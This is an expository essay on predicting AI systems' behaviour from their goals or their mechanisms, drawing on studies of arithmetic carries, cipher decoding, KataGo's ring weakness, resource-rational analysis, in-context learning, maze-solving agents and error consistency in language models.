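*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) traces language models' difficulty with long numbers, and with adding several numbers at once, to the order in which they write. People carry from right to left, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. For example, 347 + 652 is 999, but 348 + 652 is 1,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer. A model that writes one digit at a time has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.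 If it looked only at the next column, it would find 4 + 5 = 9 in both sums and couldn't tell whether to expect a carry.

This limit is like the bridge's, since longer chains demand more of the model. But it depends on how the model is used. A model that writes out its working from right to left, or runs a program to do the sum, doesn't need to handle the whole chain at once. Errors a model makes when answering immediately don't show that it would make them with those aids.

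### Ciphers and likely sentences

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "work" becomes "jbex". Decoding reverses the shift and is equally easy whatever the message says. A forecaster who knows only that a model's task is to decode accurately has no reason to expect more mistakes on some sentences than on others of the same length.

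McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Sometimes it replaced the correct answer with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do". In other cases its answer mentioned codes or decryption although the message did not, apparently because the instructions had.

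These mistakes follow from GPT-4's initial training, which was to predict the next piece of text. One test sentence was "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on". Suppose the network's internal decoding is unreliable and favours "thanking" over "thinking" by only 20 to 1, while "our way of thinking" is 1,000 times as common in ordinary English as "our way of thanking". Together, these give odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "thinking", the wrong word. If the decoding favoured "thanking" by a million to one, the right word would win easily.

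The error therefore shows both that the decoding is unreliable, which is a fact about the mechanism, and that the model favours likely text, which is a fact about its training objective. For a forecaster, the second fact is as useful as finding a better goal, because the same objective predicts mistakes in other tasks with unlikely answers. Moving the coin similarly exposed a goal of the CoinRun agent that training had left hidden. GPT-4's developers, however, already knew that they had trained it to predict text, and forecasters went wrong only if they assumed that the instruction in the prompt had completely replaced that objective.

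GPT-4 decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences. A system that only produced likely text would ignore the coded message and almost never decode one, so the goal of producing likely text doesn't fully explain GPT-4's behaviour either. Its behaviour fits a mixture in which the training objective matters more when the evidence from the message is weak.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that works through problems in steps before answering and had also been trained to reach correct answers. It did much better than GPT-4 overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also used fewer reasoning tokens (the pieces of text it writes while working out an answer) when the answer was likely. Training for correct answers had thus reduced the influence of the first objective,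 predicting text, without removing it.

The o1-preview figures are two years old and are not a good estimate of how well current models decode ciphers. Any model that can write and run a few lines of code can decode a shift cipher exactly. A test of whether a newer model still leans towards likely text would have to rule out code and use messages long or unusual enough that the model sometimes fails, because a model that gets everything right gives no evidence either way.

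### Overload and unfamiliarity

Sorting the failures by what the system ran up against gives a less tidy picture than Simon's bridge.

| Failure | Too much for the system? | Unlike its training? | Sign of another objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo loses a ring | Partly, since more search helps | Yes | No |
| Taxi network loses its place | Partly, since the intersections overlap | Yes | No, though its wandering is |
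| Language model misses a long chain of carries | Yes | Partly, since such chains are rare | No |
| GPT-4 writes a likelier sentence | Partly, since its decoding is unreliable | Partly, since unlikely sentences are rare | Yes |

The ring is the clearest case that Simon's bridge doesn't cover. Amateurs can quickly learn to handle it, so it doesn't require exceptional ability. KataGo's network could also learn to handle particular rings once a tiny share of its training games included them. Its earlier training hadn't required this skill.

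Read strictly, Simon's argument doesn't apply here, because KataGo wasn't adapted to rings. Simon also knew that a system can fail outside its usual surroundings, as his clock does on a rolling ship. But he concluded that behaviour shows the mechanism when a task demands too much, which is too narrow for trained systems. I would say the mechanism shows wherever adaptation hasn't determined the behaviour, either because the system couldn't meet the demand or because nothing in its history made it learn to.

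The two causes interact. A network's capacity is limited, so training uses it for common situations. According to Wu, KataGo could have learned to count liberties correctly in rings, but the position came up too rarely to justify the extra computation. A larger network wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. Beckmann and colleagues found that a taxi network made illegal moves on 8.5% of test rides, while a smaller one, with about a quarter as many numbers in its internal state at each step, did so on 3.3%.

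The distinction between overload and unfamiliar situations still helps a forecaster decide where to look for errors. Overload usually involves a load that can be measured, such as the number of digits in a sum. A tester can increase it until the system starts to fail, then forecast more failures beyond that point. Unfamiliar situations can't be ordered this way, so failures in them can go unnoticed. KataGo was available from 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their program found it.

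If KataGo loses because of a ring of stones only once in several thousand games, the weakness hardly affects its average regret, and forecasts of ordinary games remain excellent. But an attacker can bring about that rare position in nearly every game. Similarly, a detour that is unusual for most taxis would be routine for one working near a building site. A forecast based on a system's average record depends on the future containing roughly the same mix of situations.

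### What could researchers predict from the internals?

Knowledge of the mechanism should be most valuable when it identifies a failure before anyone has seen it, but in Go the attacker found the ring by playing, and needed only KataGo's responses. Wang and colleagues later compared the network's activity in ring positions with its activity in almost identical positions where one changed stone broke the ring. Several parts of the 26th layer reacted very differently, which suggests where a fuller explanation might be found. However, they could make this comparison only because they already knew about rings.

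Wu's explanation also came afterwards, but it did predict that in new positions a surrounded group would cause no trouble if the surrounding stones didn't link back to themselves. This held in the positions he tried. The explanation didn't predict how programs with a different design would behave, and the transformer's losses had to be discovered by experiment.

For the taxi network, the behavioural tests came first, and a study of its internals corrected the diagnosis two years later. Beckmann and colleagues then tested their account, which attributed the network's failures to long, unfamiliar rides. If they were right, moving the destination further away should lower the score on the test that compares two routes to the same place, even if the network still tracked where both routes ended. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while the network identified the correct final intersection for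 both routes in 99.8% of cases.

The clearest example of predicting a failure from a system's mechanism comes from a single-layer transformer trained to add multi-digit numbers. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) shows that it works on each digit of the answer separately, in parallel, with different methods for the first, middle and last digits. This analysis implied that the network would do badly on one rare kind of sum, and an experiment confirmed it. Testing on random sums might have required a very large sample to reveal the problem.

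In the cipher study, McCoy and colleagues based their prediction on the training objective. Language models learn to predict text, so the researchers expected accuracy to depend on how likely the answer was, and then tested this. They didn't need to examine GPT-4's internals, which OpenAI had not published. This worked because the objective was known and its effect was broad. The same reasoning wouldn't have predicted KataGo's mistake with the ring, since KataGo was trained to win and the mistake made it lose.

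## Can a system's limits be written into its goal?

If David Wu is right, KataGo misjudges rings of stones because handling them correctly wasn't worth the extra computation. Someone who knew how limited KataGo's computation was, and how rare rings are, might have expected a weakness of this kind without examining the network. Some psychologists and AI researchers take this approach to imperfect systems in general. They still assume the system does the best it can, but they take into account the time and computation needed to work out what to do.

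### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson turned goal-based prediction into a research procedure, which he called rational analysis, in his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought*. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list its six steps:

1. State precisely what the system's goals are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
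3. Make as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits.
4. Work out the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.
5. Compare this with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and start again.

The second step uses the environment that shaped the system, which may differ from the one in which an experimenter tests it. Lieder and Griffiths report that this difference can explain several apparent errors, such as the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Like the route planner with an outdated map, a person who makes such an error may be reasoning in a way that suits the environment that shaped them but not the test.

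The third step causes trouble because people's limits are often severe. For many problems, finding the exact optimum would take more computation than any brain could perform. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that rational analysis can't account for mistakes that come from limited resources.

### Payoff minus cost

Resource-rational analysis replaces the third step with an account of which operations the system can perform and what each one costs. The forecaster then looks for the method that makes the best use of them. In the notation of *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023), the score of a method h is

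RR(h) = E[ u(result) ] − E[ cost(t, ρ) ],

where E means the expected value, u(result) is the payoff from the result, t is the time the method takes, and ρ stands for the resources it ties up, such as memory or attention. These have a cost because the system could have used them for something else. A system is resource-rational if it uses the method with the highest score among those it can run.

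Suppose someone has to choose between two options, one of which pays $1 and the other nothing. They can imagine how the choice will turn out, and each imagined outcome points to the right option 70% of the time. If they follow the majority, they are right 70% of the time with one imagined outcome, 78% with three and 84% with five. If imagining each outcome takes time worth 5 cents, their average winnings minus the value of that time are 65, 63 and 59 cents, so the best method is to imagine one outcome and act on it. The table shows how the best method changes with the prize and the value of time.

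| Prize | Cost of each imagined outcome | Best number to imagine | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 cents | 1 | 30% |
| $1 | 2 cents | 5 | 16% |
| $2 | 5 cents | 5 | 16% |

A soft-optimal policy fitted to the first row would also predict a slip rate of about 16% when the prize doubles. But it has no term for time, so it would still predict 30% in the second row, where only the cost of time has changed.

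Lieder and Griffiths describe a similar analysis of a habit that looks irrational. When one of two options pays off more often than the other, people and other animals tend to choose it about as often as it pays off, instead of every time. Someone who imagined a single outcome before each choice and acted on it would do the same.

The method can also show that people fall short of the best use of their resources. In some experiments, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and earn more if they make more judgements. According to Lieder and Griffiths, participants collect more evidence before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

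Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people use good methods that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found for most decisions, so nobody has to carry out this optimisation in their head. They expect the result to be only roughly optimal, because those processes have limits too.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

The resources human thinking uses are hard to measure, and researchers can't rerun a person's upbringing under different conditions, though they can retrain a small neural network that way. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used rational analysis to study in-context learning, a network's ability to adapt its predictions to the sequence it is given without changing its weights.

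In the simplest task that Wurgaft and colleagues study, each urn contains several kinds of ball in fixed proportions. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network has to predict the next ball from the draws alone, with no label for the urn. The researchers compare the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor stores all the training urns and works out which of them the draws probably came from. The generalising predictor stores no urns and starts by treating every possible mixture of balls as equally likely.

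Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red, and the draws so far are red, red and white. These draws are four times as likely from the first urn as from the second. The memorising predictor therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first urn and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to red on the next draw. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour, so it assigns red a probability of (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.60.

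The memorising predictor does better on the training urns but can fail badly on a new one. Suppose a new urn is 60% red, and 60 of the first 100 balls drawn from it are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives 0.60. Their average log losses on further draws are 0.78 and 0.67 nats. The memorising predictor therefore does worse than always giving red a probability of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69 nats.

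Training rewards a network only for predicting sequences from the training urns. A forecaster who knew only this goal would expect every network to memorise. Networks trained on few urns do memorise, but those trained on many urns behave like the generalising predictor throughout a training run of ordinary length. With an intermediate number of urns, a network generalises first and then switches to memorising, so further training makes it worse on new urns.

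### Loss against complexity

To explain this pattern, Wurgaft and colleagues add two limits to the goal: networks favour simple solutions, and each further step of training teaches them less than the one before. The logarithm of the odds that a network memorises is then

γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The first term measures the evidence for memorising. N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. The second term penalises complexity. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them by writing each predictor as a program, compressing the code with any tables it needs, and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor's file grows with the number of urns because it has to list them all.

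The formula has three free parameters. γ sets the weight of the evidence, α sets how quickly the benefit of further training diminishes, and β sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity. The odds give a probability p, and the forecast of the network's output is p times the memorising prediction plus (1 − p) times the generalising one.

For example, let α be 0.5, γ be 10, ΔL be 0.02 and the complexity penalty be 40. (These values are only for illustration.)

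| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Evidence minus penalty | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | −20 | almost 0 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 60 | 20 | almost 100% |

If more urns doubled the penalty to 80, the switch would come at 160,000 steps, four times as late. Adding urns would delay the switch further by reducing ΔL, because a long enough list of urns comes close to covering every mixture. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that with enough tasks a network might never switch, however long it trained.

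### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression (inferring a linear rule from examples) and classification (labelling noisy items). They trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks of a given type, and repeated this for 72 combinations of task type and settings. For each combination, they fitted the three parameters to the networks' outputs in 80% of the conditions (each a number of tasks and an amount of training) and used the other 20% to check the fit.

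The forecasts used no information about the networks' weights. On average, they explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs in regression, and had an agreement of 0.92 with the networks in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 with their outputs in the urn task. An earlier method, which fits a separate mixing weight in each condition, would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of the combinations.

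Both limits improved the forecasts. Without β, the formula penalised complexity much too heavily, and without α it predicted that networks would memorise much too soon. Leaving out any of the three parameters made the fit worse, though another set of limits might work as well.

The study doesn't show that the formula predicts behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, because the conditions held back for checking came from the same grid as the others and the test sequences came from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well. The formula implies that a network will eventually memorise completely, but many networks levelled off before that. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, brought some of them closer to the prediction. In one regression experiment,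 this worked when the rate was built up over the first 500 steps, but not when it was built up over the first 5,000.

### Forecasts outside the training conditions

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested transformers in conditions unlike their training, without fitting anything to the networks' behaviour. They used sequences of 64 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair, such as a shape and a colour, and the two parts changed independently. The rules for these changes were new in every sequence, so a network could learn only what the sequences had in common. Feder and Urbanke calculated how an ideal predictor would behave if it knew how the sequences arise but not the rules of any particular one.

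They then shuffled the labels, so that the symbols no longer matched the pairs. A predictor that still relied on the old pairs would keep making avoidable errors however long the sequence was. In the harder of two versions, its calculated long-run extra loss was 2.237 bits per symbol, compared with a predictor that knew the true rules (a bit is 0.69 nats). After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits, and the ideal predictor's was 2.299 on the same sequences. In another test, both parts of the pair switched to new rules mid-sequence. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, and the measured loss was 0.350.

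These forecasts needed no term for the networks' limits, because the networks were large enough for the task. Limits mattered when the link between symbols and pairs also changed from one sequence to the next, so that a network had to work out the pairs each time. Two-layer networks then had extra losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits after 1,024 symbols, close to the 0.124 of an ideal predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040, compared with 0.038 for an ideal predictor that looks for the pairs. The two-layer networks behaved almost as if they were solving a simpler problem optimally.

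Other work from 2026 supports the general pattern but questions the idea that networks mix two strategies. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically. As training continues, the model's error on test data rises if it learned from few tasks and falls if it learned from many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* compares networks with four ideal predictors, which either memorise or generalise, using the frequencies of either single symbols or neighbouring pairs. The networks passed through these strategies in distinct stages. With few training tasks, for example, a network briefly matched the cruder of the two memorising predictors before settling on the better one. Wurgaft and colleagues had expected to extend their formula to four predictors easily.

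*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead treats the generalising solution as the memorising one, truncated to keep only some of its statistics. If that is right, a weighted average of two predictors may accurately predict a network's outputs even though the network doesn't contain two separate strategies.

### Costs chosen after the fact

Any behaviour is resource-rational if we put a large enough penalty on the alternatives. The goal that gives a payoff of 1 to whatever a system does has the same problem. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Jones and Love, 2011) and *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) had already made a similar criticism of models of people as ideal reasoners. Researchers can choose the assumptions about prior beliefs and payoffs after seeing the data, so a good fit is weak evidence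 that people reason optimally. Adding penalties for using resources gives researchers more assumptions to choose.

An exchange about a perceptual illusion shows how this can happen. One heavy box can feel heavier than the same box together with two light ones. Critics told Lieder and Griffiths that no ideal reasoner would make this judgement. Lieder and Griffiths replied with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, adjust both towards what they expect of ordinary objects, and multiply the results. Adjusting the two volumes towards each other makes the single box seem heavier, while adjusting the densities towards each other makes it seem lighter. Whether the model produces the illusion therefore depends on the strength of each adjustment, and Lieder and Griffiths knew about the illusion before they built the model.

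In a commentary on the same article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that its examples use a different kind of limit for each mental ability, such as time for decisions and storage for memory. They proposed using one limit everywhere, the amount of information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths answered that the limits do differ, and that researchers should measure each one independently or test it on behaviour it was not designed to explain. They admitted that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behaviour being explained, which makes the models hard to refute.

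A cost estimated from behaviour can still forecast later behaviour if we keep the estimate fixed. Take the firm whose best price is 60 before a sales tax. If it faces a tax of t per item and keeps charging 60, it loses (t/2)² compared with charging the best price. Suppose it ignores a tax of 10, losing 25, but adjusts fully to a tax of 20, avoiding a loss of 100. The cost of working out a new price must then be between 25 and 100. We can forecast that the firm will ignore every tax below 10 and adjust to every tax above 20, and a single exception would prove us wrong. If we revised the cost after each exception, we would not be forecasting anything.

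By this standard, Wurgaft and colleagues did fairly well. They fitted three parameters to hundreds of conditions, and their formula also predicted that the delay before networks switch to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks. Experiments broadly confirmed this, although the two longest runs did not match the prediction. The penalty for complexity, β, also fell as the networks got wider, as we would expect if it reflected a real limit on capacity.

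But Wurgaft and colleagues also adjusted their measure of complexity after seeing the results. In three classification experiments, the memorising and generalising predictors had compressed files of about the same size, although the networks strongly favoured memorising when there were few items. In those three experiments only, they multiplied the file size of the generalising predictor's code by five, which mostly repaired the fit. They openly describe this as a fix for a weakness in their measure, which depends on how hard a solution is to write as a computer program. That may be a poor guide to how hard the solution is for a transformer to learn.

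### Does the goal or the limit do the work?

Simon argued in 1991 that the assumption of optimality in Anderson's programme yields few predictions by itself. Most of the predictive power, he said, comes from additional assumptions about the environment and people's limits, which researchers can discover only by studying behaviour. He was applying his argument about well-adapted systems to Anderson's theory.

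Simon would be largely right about the choice between two options. The goal determines which option is better, but the slip rate depends entirely on the cost of time and the reliability of each imagined outcome. The urn networks are less clear, because Wurgaft and colleagues derived both predictors by asking what would be optimal, first for the training urns and then for all possible urns. The two predictors set the whole range of forecasts, and the limits only determine where in that range a network falls. Simon's objection is therefore weaker where a task has few good solutions, and stronger for human reasoning, where many rules of thumb might work about equally well.

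### Optimal answers that nobody can compute

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) raise a different problem in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*. In many models, people behave as if they had solved a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. Suppose a host wants the best possible party, where each pair of guests improves the evening if they get on and spoils it if they don't. With 40 acquaintances there are about a trillion possible guest lists. Checking a million lists a second would take nearly two weeks, and with 60 acquaintances it would take more than 36,000 years. Cleverer methods can be much faster, but no known method avoids this kind of growth for every set of acquaintances.

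Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the usual reply, that people find an approximately optimal answer, doesn't rescue the explanation. For some problems, even a good approximation takes too much computation. An answer that is close in value can also have a completely different structure. Suppose the host knows five teachers and five musicians, and the two groups dislike each other. A party of the teachers scores 100 and a party of the musicians 99. If the host invites the musicians, the party is 99% optimal, but a forecaster who predicted the optimal guest list would get every guest wrong.

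As with the two route planners, small regret doesn't guarantee the same choice of actions. Resource-rational analysis doesn't remove this problem. Lieder and Griffiths can reply that the host never searches through the lists and only uses a method that evolution or experience has found. But finding a good method may be just as hard as solving the original problem, and the forecaster has to find it too. Lieder and Griffiths also concede that when many mechanisms perform almost equally well, adaptation need not produce the resource-rational one.

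The transformer studies avoid the problem by using tasks whose ideal answers researchers can calculate, but the calculation quickly becomes difficult. Feder and Urbanke used 64 symbols when the link between symbols and pairs was fixed, but only 16 when it changed with every sequence. There are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 symbols to pairs (many of them equivalent), and the ideal predictor has to take all of them into account. For the much richer text used to train large language models, nobody can write down the ideal predictor.

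### Goal-based forecast or partial mechanism?

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as including the cost of cognitive resources in an agent's utility function. On this view, the limits are part of the goal, but anyone using the forecast still has to find out what the costs are. Unlike the prize in the choice between two options, which is a fact about the surroundings, the time it takes to imagine an outcome is a fact about the person. Simon wrote in 1955 that what we call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin" of an organism. He later called this kind of fact the inner environment, which is a better term for it.

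A goal with measured limits is therefore a partial model of the mechanism, although it is much less detailed than the internal models discussed earlier. Suppose we know that a route planner has to answer within a thousandth of a second on a cheap phone. We can predict that it uses some shortcut and sometimes returns a slower route. We can't tell whether it underestimates motorway speeds or ignores small roads, and these shortcuts fail on different trips. The limit therefore helps us predict how often the planner will make mistakes, but not on which trips. The 90 km/h assumption does identify the trips. Lieder and Griffiths add more realistic limits until the model's predictions are accurate enough, and they expect the model to become more like the real mechanism as they do so.

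If the limits come from fitting past behaviour, the forecast is also partly a behavioural model. The formula for the urn networks combines all three kinds of forecast, because its two predictors come from the task, its bias towards simplicity from what researchers know about neural networks, and its parameters from the networks' outputs. A forecaster can recalculate both predictors for a new set of urns without observing the network, but needs a new value of β for a wider network. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β fell smoothly with width, so it might be possible to estimate the new value in advance, but most of their experiments used only three widths.

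A measured limit may also depend on the goal. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people vary how much visual memory they use according to the benefits and drawbacks of using more, rather than dividing a fixed amount among the things they see. If so, a forecaster who relies on a limit measured in a low-stakes laboratory task would expect too many mistakes when the decision matters.

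## Do goals predict today's AI agents?

Researchers could calculate the ideal answer for the urn networks, but they can rarely do so for language-model agents, which work through a task by taking an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action. An agent's goal usually comes as a written instruction, such as "fix this bug". A forecaster who expects the agent to do whatever best serves that instruction assumes that it is good enough at the task and isn't pursuing something else.

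### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent on a task with a known best answer. The agent, built on OpenAI's fairly small open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to mazes with only one path between any two squares. The researchers worked out the shortest paths with A* search and counted how many of the agent's moves were optimal.

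The agent's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. They were optimal 100% of the time on open floor and 67% in mazes, but part of that difference doesn't reflect the agent's skill, because two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal on open floor and only one does in a maze. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

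As with the driver who misses a turn, the agent's result was easier to predict than its individual moves. In one set of grids, 74% of its moves were optimal. It would have succeeded about 5% of the time if it had needed ten optimal moves in a row. It actually reached the goal in 76% of trials, because it could step back after a mistake.

Some of the mistakes had a pattern. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The agent still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always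 override this. Knowing about this habit lets a forecaster predict mistakes that they couldn't predict from the assigned goal alone.

### Reading the agent's map

The agent's other wrong moves could come from a wrong picture of the grid, like the route planner's outdated map. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to identify each square's contents from the agent's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. On average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves.

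| Grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Many of the agent's mistakes are therefore consistent with pursuing the assigned goal using an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since one or two of the four moves are usually optimal on any map.

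The decoded map predicted the agent's moves less well than the true grid did, though. The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time and on the true grid 87% of the time. The decoded map correctly predicted roughly 8% of all moves that the true grid missed, but it missed about 12% that the true grid predicted. The 58% covers only moves already known to be mistakes, so a forecaster would have to know in advance when the agent was about to go wrong to benefit from the decoded map.

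Arghal and colleagues also judged the moves against several likely positions for the agent and the goal, instead of only the most likely position for each. The agent's moves then fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid. This comparison favours the decoded maps, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal.

A second probe was designed to read the agent's plans. Using the activity after the model had written out its reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its best result for a run of five moves was 7%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The probe recovers only part of what the activity determines, because by the end of its reasoning the model gives its next move a probability close to 1, and an exact copy would predict that move almost every time.

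The experiment also leaves open whether the agent acts on the map that the probe reads. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer, at the places where they had read it, the agent's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and then only at certain points in the text.

### Abilities left unused

An agent can also fall short because it doesn't use an ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this with the score

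(model's result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of four by 0.4 cm. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimates. The simulated builder's result is the best that the model's abilities allow.

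With four blocks, two chosen at random add up to 15 cm on average, and the two tallest add up to 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm, the model's score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. The model's average tower is within 5% of the tallest possible, so its regret is small, but it has missed a third of the improvement that its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. The length of the text the models had to process didn't explain the drop in measurements.

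The score differs from plain performance. In a harder task, the models had to plan two towers of equal height and then build them, while the environment randomly changed some of their actions and inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to follow a building plan, but it did no better than the others at the full task.

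Testing a skill separately therefore overstates how well a model will apply it in a longer task. The shortfall is partly predictable, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it, and telling it that the answer didn't matter increased it.

Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be trading accuracy against time, as in resource-rational analysis. The block experiments can't distinguish that trade-off from carelessness. They also cover only one simple environment, and the models are now more than a year old.

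### Scattered errors and consistent errors

If someone asks a model the same question many times, its wrong answers may be the same each time or vary from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and a scattered part (variance):

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that is scattered. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely scattered.

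Suppose a question has four possible answers, of which A is right. One model always answers B, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another answers A 40% of the time, and B, C and D 20% of the time each. Measured by squared differences, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues use, the second model's error is 1.2. Of that error, 0.48 is consistent and 0.72 is scattered, so its error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

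Anyone who has watched the first model can predict its next answer. For the second, even a forecaster who knows the exact percentages has an average log loss of 1.33 nats per answer, barely better than the 1.39 from random guessing. No forecast based on the question alone can do better on average. Assuming the model has a different goal doesn't help, because a goal gives the same forecast every time the question comes up. A better forecast needs information that differs between runs, such as the reasoning the model has written so far.

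We can improve our predictions when a model's errors are consistent. The model that always answers B may have learned something false, or it may be pursuing something other than the right answer, and we can't tell which from a single question. If its wrong answers to many questions have something in common, that may be evidence of a different goal, as the wrong moves towards a useless key were.

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models exam questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, and ran each model at least 30 times per question. The models' errors varied more from run to run on questions that took longer reasoning. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Errors varied more among the longer half of the runs than among the shorter half, although the share of correct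 answers was about the same. A forecaster should therefore be less sure what mistakes a model will make when it takes unusually long over a question.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers got larger, their consistent error shrank much faster than their scattered error, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

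The paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. The measurements support a narrower claim, because error-incoherence is the share of the error that is inconsistent, not the amount of error. Suppose a larger model cuts the consistent part of its error from 0.20 to 0.02 and the inconsistent part from 0.20 to 0.08. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, so the assigned goal predicts its behaviour much better than before.

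The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe their models' training objectives matched what people wanted there. They warn that where the objective is wrong, consistent error could become the main kind of error as models improve.

Averaging repeated attempts reduces scattered errors but not consistent ones. Averaging ten answers from the second model would reduce its scattered error from 0.72 to 0.072 and leave its consistent error at 0.48. Hägele and colleagues found the same kind of reduction when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. A forecaster who knows the goal can therefore predict the average of several runs better than a single run. Averaging helps less with agents, because an action such as deleting a file takes effect before it can be averaged with other attempts.

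### Dependable on short tasks

How far an agent falls short depends heavily on the length of its task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the non-profit METR updates as it tests new systems, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It normally runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating success to task length.

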